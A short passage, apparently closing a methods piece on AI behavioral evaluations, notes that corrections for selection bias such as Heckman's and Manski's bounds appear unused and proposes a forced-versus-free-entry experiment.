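OpenAI's replay needs no explicit reweighting, and stratified sampling remains a proposal in that work.

No published behavioral evaluation of an AI model appears to use Heckman's correction or Manski's bounds, and no published experiment appears to randomize a router's threshold to measure misbehavior. The experiment with forced and free groups also appears untried, but it would be the easiest to start with because many evaluators already have the forced group. They would need to choose a situation that a useful number of runs would reach, and add runs that start earlier and let the model decide whether to enter it.
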